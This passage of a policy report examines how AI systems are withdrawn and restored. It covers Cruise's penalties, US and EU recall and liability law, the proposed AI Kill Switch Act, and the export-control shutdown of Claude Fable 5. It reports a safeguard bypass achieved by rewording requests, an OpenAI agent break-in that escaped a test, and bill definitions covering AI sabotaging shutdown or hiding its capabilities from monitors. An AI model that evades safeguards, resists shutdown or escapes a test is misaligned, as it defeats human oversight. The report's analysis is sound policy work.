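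NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise in September 2024, and Cruise amended four crash reports. Two months later, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving the agency a false record. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. In a separate state case, Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle allegations that could have brought a $1.5 million fine, according to Fortune (2024).

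The two federal penalties came to $2 million, while GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since buying it. Losing the California permit was a much heavier punishment. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the taxi business and work instead on self-driving technology for personal vehicles (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* quotes GM's reasons, which were growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM did not blame the crash, but losing a year of service in its home market probably made it harder for Cruise to compete.

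### Conditions for return

Before returning a system to service, the company should be able to explain the failure well enough to reproduce it and show that the repair prevents it. OpenAI had no such explanation when it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026. A failure may have several causes. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the Cruise crash, concluded that it could not assign a single root cause and listed contributing factors instead. When there are several factors, a company has to decide which ones it must fix before the system returns. It should also find out why its original tests missed the fault, or they may miss the next one.

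Someone independent should test the repair, because the people who made it want it to work and may share the assumptions that led to the fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend bringing in outside auditors and red teams, and demand an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If the company can't find a reliable enough repair, it should retire the model. A company whose contracts promise near-constant service is under pressure to bring a model back too soon.

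Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and GM, reported that the evidence so far did not establish that staff had intended to mislead regulators. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The firm had disclosed that it had not interviewed the regulators and was still reviewing documents, and a company may accept a charge partly to avoid a trial. Even so, the January report alone gave a more favorable impression of Cruise than the company's later admission supports. It would be better for a regulator to choose the investigator, or at least to agree to the choice and receive the full findings directly.

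The system should then return to limited service, such as for a small group of users or in one city, for long enough to show whether the fault recurs. As a rough guide, the rule of three implies that if a fault used to appear once in 20,000 uses, about 60,000 uses without a recurrence would show with 95% confidence that it had become rarer. At 2,000 uses a day, that would take 30 days.

Checking a fix by counting failures on the road doesn't work for very rare faults. If a crash like the one in San Francisco happened once in five million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive 15 million miles without another such crash to show an improvement, about three times as far as its cars had ever driven. The company would instead have had to stage the crash on a test track or in simulation, with a dummy under the car, and vary the speed, the lighting and the position of the body.

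The last condition is a published account of what happened, what the company repaired and who tested the repair. Without it, deployers can't judge whether to switch the system back on, and other companies can't look for the same fault in their own products. An account of a jailbreak may have to omit details that would help attackers, but the company can give those to regulators and competitors in confidence. Cruise published its lawyers' findings, which strongly criticized its leaders, and a redacted version of Exponent's analysis. Publishing them was the best part of its response, though it came almost four months after the crash.

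### What an apology must contain

A company usually apologises at the moment when it most wants good publicity. The apology is worth more if it tells people things that the company would rather keep quiet, and gives them a way to check what it does next. It should state:

- what happened, including the worst part of it
- who was harmed, including people who never used the product
- what the company knew, when it knew it, and which of its decisions were wrong
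- what it will do for those people, beyond any compensation the law requires
- what it will change, by what date, and how outsiders can confirm that it has done so

Meta's admission that Muse Image had "missed the mark" covers almost none of this. But a short statement may be enough when a company removes an unpopular option within days and nobody has suffered serious harm.

In its announcement, Character.AI called its ban on open-ended chat for minors an "extraordinary" step and presented it as more conservative than what its competitors were doing. Futurism noticed that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits over harm to young users or cite any internal safety research. The ban may well protect teenagers, but parents who read only the announcement would not have learned about the alleged harm to other children, which they would need to know about to decide whether to talk to their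 own.

Cruise was more frank in January 2024, when it said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Readers could compare this statement with the lawyers' report, which named senior managers and quoted their messages. But regulators had already exposed the omission, so Cruise gave up little by admitting it. An equally frank statement on 3 October, when more than 100 employees knew about the dragging and the regulators did not, would have required the company to give up more, but it would have been much more valuable.

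Lawyers often advise against being this frank because opponents may use an admission in court. That risk can justify leaving questions of legal fault to a judge, but it doesn't justify withholding facts that people need to protect themselves, such as which version had the flaw, when it was in use and what it did.

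## Who has a legal duty to withdraw a system, and who can order it

After one of Cruise's taxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, the company kept running its taxis for three more weeks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles stopped the taxis there by suspending a permit. Both federal penalties against Cruise were for omissions from its crash reports, not for keeping the taxis running. The woman could sue for her injuries whatever the regulators did.

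A company's duty to act, an authority's power to order it to act, and the company's liability to the people it harms are legally separate. A company may have no duty to withdraw a product but still owe damages to everyone the product injures. An authority may also be able to order a withdrawal that the company had no duty to make on its own initiative.

### Suing over a late withdrawal

American courts take many of their rules on dangerous products from earlier cases. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised those rules in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it doesn't bind them.

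Section 10 covers warnings. A seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out the four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know about the risk.
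3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In that case, Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car. Three years earlier, the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently passed nothing on. The court predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would recognise a duty to warn after sale, and let Jenks's side present the claim at trial.

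The provider of a chatbot can usually meet these conditions for its own users, because it can contact them through their accounts. It can't warn people who never used the product, such as the women in Grok's pictures, unless it can find out who they are.

Section 11, which covers recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall or the seller has begun one voluntarily. In both cases, the victim must also show that the seller carried out the recall unreasonably. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, dismisses the claim that a company "should have recalled sooner" as "garbage". Bexis is partisan but cites a very long list of supporting decisions, including some from the highest courts of New York, Kentucky and Kansas.

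The Restatement keeps the rule narrow because companies continually make their products safer, and requiring them to recall older versions after every improvement would be enormously expensive. It also says government agencies are better placed than courts to gather data on the effects of a recall.

The first reason is weak for an AI system that runs on its provider's computers, since the provider doesn't have to track down thousands of machines as a tractor maker would. The second still applies, because a jury in one injured patient's case doesn't hear from the patients the same tool has helped.

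Someone harmed by a chatbot may not need section 11, because the provider supplies each new answer, whereas a tractor maker sells each tractor only once. If the provider learns on Monday that its model gives dangerous medical advice and keeps it running, a person harmed by Tuesday's advice can argue that supplying it was negligent. This argument seems good, but courts have only begun to hear such cases.

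In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, should be the main basis of liability for large general-purpose models. He would also make negligence easier to prove. He thinks a jury should hear the case, even without further evidence of what the developer did wrong, if a model behaves much as a human criminal would or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

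Ramakrishnan also identifies a serious weakness of liability. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangers, because victims can use the findings as evidence against them. Section 10 partly counters this by covering risks that a seller should have known about, but it is hard for an outsider to prove what a laboratory would have found. He concludes that governments or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

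### Recalls of cars and medical devices

For cars and medical devices, American statutes impose much of the duty to withdraw products that courts have declined to create. A vehicle manufacturer that determines that its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, then notify owners and repair the defect free of charge. Courts have held that a company can't postpone the deadline by refusing to decide whether a defect exists. If the company denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate, hear its arguments and order a recall.

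That procedure can take many months, and a recall doesn't necessarily take a car off the road. Waymo, for example, had already updated its cars' software when it filed its recall on 19 November 2026. A week earlier, California's motor vehicle department could act much faster because Waymo needs its permission to operate without a driver. A regulator that grants a permit can usually stop a service faster than one that must prove a defect.

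A company that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a risk to health must generally report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting. Manufacturers start nearly all device recalls themselves. But if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to immediately stop distributing it and tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within ten days, and only then can the FDA turn the order into a recall. This two-stage procedure is a good model for AI because it protects patients immediately while giving the company a quick chance to object.

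Neither regime covers most chatbots. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. If a hospital uses a general chatbot to triage emergency patients, and the provider never offered it for that purpose, the provider may have no duty to the FDA, even though the danger to patients is the same as with a chatbot sold for triage.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates a duty to withdraw that does not yet apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities. In the Act, "high-risk"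 is a legal category narrower than this report's "high-stakes".

Article 26(5) requires deployers, such as hospitals and employers, to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They don't have to wait for the provider to agree before suspending use. This duty would settle the question that American agencies faced over Grok in January 2026, at least for high-risk systems.

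Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. That could conflict with an urgent repair, so a provider should switch the system off, save a copy and report the incident before starting repairs.

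### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 20 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys.

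Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, because the new regulation did not postpone it. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the rules that define them, so the article probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

A further exemption, for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, may matter more than the delay. It lasts until a system's design changes significantly. It covers the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies in 2029. A competitor that launches a similar recruitment tool in January 2028 must comply from the start. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including some that would make the system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August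 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent has no such exemption. It covers tools built for that purpose and any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. For these systems, the ban is the closest thing now in force to a duty to withdraw. If a company can't make its safeguards adequate, it can't lawfully put the system on the European market.

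### Who can order a withdrawal in Europe

Since August 2026, national authorities have had the power to order companies to withdraw AI systems under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

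The authority has to find both a danger and a breach of the Act. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so in practice an authority can use the power mainly against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules. Until then, Article 79 is of little use against a recruitment tool that discriminates, though the tool may break other laws.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, decides whether to order the withdrawal of many of the best-known systems. The July regulation gave it sole responsibility for most systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach. It can also close a case by accepting binding promises from the company.

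The AI Office can enforce its decisions with periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of European competition regulators. The comparison is fair, but competition cases often take years. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the Office has up to four months just to say whether it will.

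The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the models behind chatbots and many other products. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". This is in effect an order, because if the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

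The Commission can request safety measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, even though withdrawal is the more drastic step. A court would probably still require the Commission to show that a withdrawal was proportionate, but it would be better if the text included the condition.

### The new Product Liability Directive

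The EU's new Product Liability Directive also changes who pays for damage caused by defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

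The new directive creates no duty to withdraw a system, but it makes delaying withdrawal more expensive. Previously, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. It can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. A provider that runs a model on its own computers still controls it, so the provider can hardly argue that the model became dangerous after leaving its control.

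Courts can also consider a recall when they decide whether a product was defective. This is reasonable, since a recall is often good evidence of a defect, but it gives a company's lawyers another reason to argue against a recall. The risk of further injuries, for which the company would also have to pay, is a reason to recall the product.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property and the loss of private data. A patient harmed by following a chatbot's advice to stop taking insulin could claim compensation. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool would have to rely on other laws.

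### American rules for frontier models

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Both laws rely on disclosure, and neither lets the state order a model off the market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The fine is up to $1 million per violation.

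SB 53 also lets the state's attorney general sue a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. So if a company writes that it will withdraw a model that crosses a certain threshold, that promise becomes enforceable in California. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been the closest thing in American law to a duty not to release a dangerous model, though courts would have had to decide much of what "unreasonable" meant. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Under the amended act, developers must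 report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can stop it in other ways, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic the same month.

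The White House Accord, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check. An audit could reveal a reason to withdraw a model, but the accord is not a law, so no one could use it to order the withdrawal.

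Congress is considering a firmer approach in the FRONTIER Act. The act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also replace at least part of the state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In November Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but she had not yet published the wording.

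### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. As of 26 November, it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. He will join the Democratic leadership in January, which should help the bill if he has to reintroduce it.

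The details below come from the sponsor's text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. That text is dated ten days before the bill was introduced. The bill would cover an AI system if its development used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

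Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from producing answers, to cut off all users or particular accounts, and to shut the system down. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
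- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown controls
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

After such an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Government inspectors would then verify that it had complied.

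The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have to obey the order while the Secretary reconsidered. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no end date for the order.

Breaking the bill's other rules could cost $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, each day of defiance would cost about two weeks of revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $20 million in under four hours. The EU's limit of 5% of daily turnover would come to about $68,000 a day for the smaller company and $6.8 million for the larger. The American $20 million penalty is higher in both cases but, unlike the EU limit, does not rise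 with a company's revenue.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | A safety defect | Manufacturer, or NHTSA after hearing it | 5 working days to report | About $139m for a related series of violations |
| US medical device recalls | A risk to health; for an FDA order, probable serious harm or death | Manufacturer or FDA | 10 working days to report; an FDA order can take effect at once | Fines, seizure or prosecution |
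| AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A high-risk system breaks the rules | Provider | Immediately | €15m or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) (same dates) | Use as instructed may endanger people | Deployer | Without undue delay | €15m or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 79 | A dangerous system breaks the rules | National authority or AI Office | At most 15 working days | €15m or 3%; €35m or 7% for banned practices |
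| AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Set in the request | €15m or 3% |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Developer, which must report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | Developer, which must report | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Set in the order | $20m a day |

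### What the bill would miss

The sponsors claim more for the bill than its text supports. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and the break-in began inside a test. The bill also covers systems offered to others, but OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI's agents did leave the test, so a court might accept that the later stages happened outside it, but it would be much better to make that explicit in the bill.

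The bill would fit the Fable 5 case even less well. The government acted after researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the bypass let the model identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Finding a bypass is not one of the four incidents, and the Secretary could issue an order only after one of them had occurred. Under the bill's text, a credible risk matters only for the measures that companies might have to prepare, although one supporter says in the sponsors' announcement that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

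For deliberate misuse, that could be after ten people had died. The FRONTIER Act's imminent-risk trigger would allow earlier action, but it would require officials to predict harm, which is easier to get wrong and to abuse.

### Whether governments should have an emergency power

One argument for an emergency power to order withdrawal is that companies are reluctant to withdraw a model that earns them money. Governments already accept this reasoning for other dangerous products, as the FDA's power over medical devices shows. Private lawsuits can't replace such a power because they usually come after the injury, and American courts leave recall decisions to government agencies.

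An order to withdraw a system could also give victims a stronger claim. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a company that carries out a government-ordered recall carelessly is liable for the harm that results. If courts treated an ordered shutdown as a recall, a company that carelessly left one access route open could have to compensate the people harmed through it.

The main danger of giving the government power to order a withdrawal is that officials could use it for political ends. The government buys AI, regulates it, and is the subject of many chatbot answers. An official could shut down a company that had refused a contract, or one whose chatbot gave unflattering answers about the president, and call it a safety measure. Even without an order, a company that knew it could lose its main product overnight might quietly adjust what its chatbot says about the government, and outsiders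 would probably never find out.

The Kill Switch Act's triggers are so loose that an official looking for a pretext could probably find one for every leading model. Three of the four triggers require no harm. AI agents fairly often do things that nobody intended, and a loss of control could include an agent that ignored an instruction in any "high-stakes context". The bill requires a response proportionate to the incident, but it doesn't require the Secretary, when issuing an order, to weigh the harm that a shutdown would do to hospitals and other users.

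Several changes would make abuse harder without making the power useless:

- **Evidence.** A technical body that doesn't answer to the Secretary should confirm in writing that there is a serious danger, within hours if necessary. The danger could be imminent, so that nobody has to wait for deaths.
- **The narrowest measure.** The order should restrict one function or group of users if that would be enough, and should take account of the people who depend on the system.
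- **Equal treatment.** The Secretary should have to explain why similar models with the same weakness may keep running.
- **A quick hearing.** A court should hear the company within ten days, as the FDA must for devices, and the government should have to prove its case.
- **An end date.** The order should lapse after 14 days unless the court extends it.
- **Published reasons.** The public should see why the government acted, with details that would help attackers going only to the judge and to Congress.

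The bill already has parts of this, since it requires a report to Congress, allows an appeal and mentions proportionality. But the Secretary reviews the Secretary's own order, and the information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information laws. European law is stronger on procedure. Under Article 79, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, though in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on breaches.

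The end date is probably the most valuable of these safeguards. Judges are often reluctant to overrule officials on national security, and a technical body can come under pressure, but if an order expires automatically, the government has to justify extending it. A company could still lose two weeks of business to a politically motivated shutdown, which is serious, but much less so than an indefinite shutdown. If the danger is real, two weeks should usually be long enough to collect evidence that would persuade a court.

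A government that thinks a model is dangerous will look for whatever law it can use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which Lieu's office calls an "awkward" way to shut down a model. A law written for another purpose is unlikely to contain the safeguards that an AI shutdown needs, which weakens the argument that it is safer to give the government no specific power to order one.

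## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

American export controls normally govern which chips, weapons parts and technical know-how companies may send abroad. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used these controls against the model, and by that night nobody could use it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

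### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, after thousands of hours of red-teaming. That day it also gave a few vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it. But Lawfare cites an official who said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay its new models, and that the company declined.

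On Thursday evening, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico report that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

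The two sides also describe Friday differently. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. It did not order a complete shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

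Anthropic completed the withdrawal in under five hours, which is quick for a worldwide product. Its other models stayed available, so most customers had a fallback. But customers had no warning, and some had to check whether their products still depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that some software switches automatically to the newest model. It advises companies to look for indirect connections to the model through sales platforms, coding tools and other suppliers.

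### What the bypass unlocked

Amazon's report is not public. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked directly to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers reworded the task. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a fix works.

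The technique was a bypass, as Anthropic calls it, because rewording the request got the researchers help that the safeguards had been set to refuse. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass, but the important question is how much it unlocked.

On 12 June Anthropic described the results as a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Such code, called a proof of concept, helps defenders understand a flaw but also gives attackers a starting point. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought this ability was what had alarmed the White House. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only the Mythos models could go on to build a complete autonomous attack.

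Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic asked to produce the proof of concept could do so, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is strong evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. The researchers had tried it on known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so their results don't show what it would have enabled Fable 5 to do on code with much harder flaws. Someone could settle this by trying the technique on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account does not describe such a test.

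### The government's case

In his letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis. The letter did not explain how the bypass would give those services these abilities.

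David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account the next day, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from being usable as a cyberweapon, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, Sacks wrote, and the administration then "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks was summarising conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

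Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude, and one accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

The complaint is partly fair if the officials' account is right. When a credible tester reports a bypass, a company can tighten its safeguards first and argue about severity later. Anthropic eventually built a fix while still maintaining that the behaviour was harmless, and it could have offered one on the Friday. But a company can't assess a threat in 90 minutes without being told what it is.

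Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a more serious claim from an anonymous source, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. No evidence for this is public. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the bypass.

Some officials may also have overestimated what Mythos had already done. On 11 June, a story spread that it had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* traces it to Senator Mark Warner's account of what the agency's director had told him. *The Once and Future Fable 4* argues that the quotation grew out of a series of misunderstandings, though Mythos had clearly been a great help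 in the exercise. Even if true, the story was not evidence about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, because it concerned what Mythos could do.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said the law did not require one.

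That may be correct, but a review would have been useful. Other agencies could have asked how the ban would affect allies and network defenders, and whether the evidence applied to both models.

| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | Moussouris's description and a summary of Anthropic's retests | Amazon's report |
| Did a China-linked group have access? | An anonymous claim | Any evidence for it |
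| Did Anthropic refuse to make a repair? | Conflicting accounts | Records of the calls |
| Did the government assess the risk itself? | Kessler's testimony that it did | The assessment |

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department can impose this requirement, effective immediately, by writing privately to a single company.

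Someone who uses a chatbot from abroad has probably not received an export, because they get answers but never the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law was insufficient.

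The department's best reply may be that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the compiled form of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes that the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

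Legal opinion was divided. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But he argues that the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate to justify a ban on all foreign access, and their adequacy was the fact in dispute.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that it is prudent to stop a possible export first and decide the technical merits later. This is clearly right for a shipment of chips, which nobody can call back, but less clearly so for a model on its maker's own computers. The maker can block the next request without stopping everything else, though nobody can take back an exploit that the model has already supplied.

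A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### Whether the trigger was adequate

Amazon's report showed that someone had found a bypass, but not that attackers knew the method or had used it to do harm. Such a finding is normally a reason to repair the flaw urgently, and to restrict the affected function if the repair takes time. On the public evidence, it did not justify withdrawing the whole model.

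The case would have been much stronger with proof that a hostile group was using the bypass. The government might have had good reason to keep that proof from the public, but it could have shared it with Anthropic in confidence. Anthropic could then have searched its stored customer data for signs of the technique.

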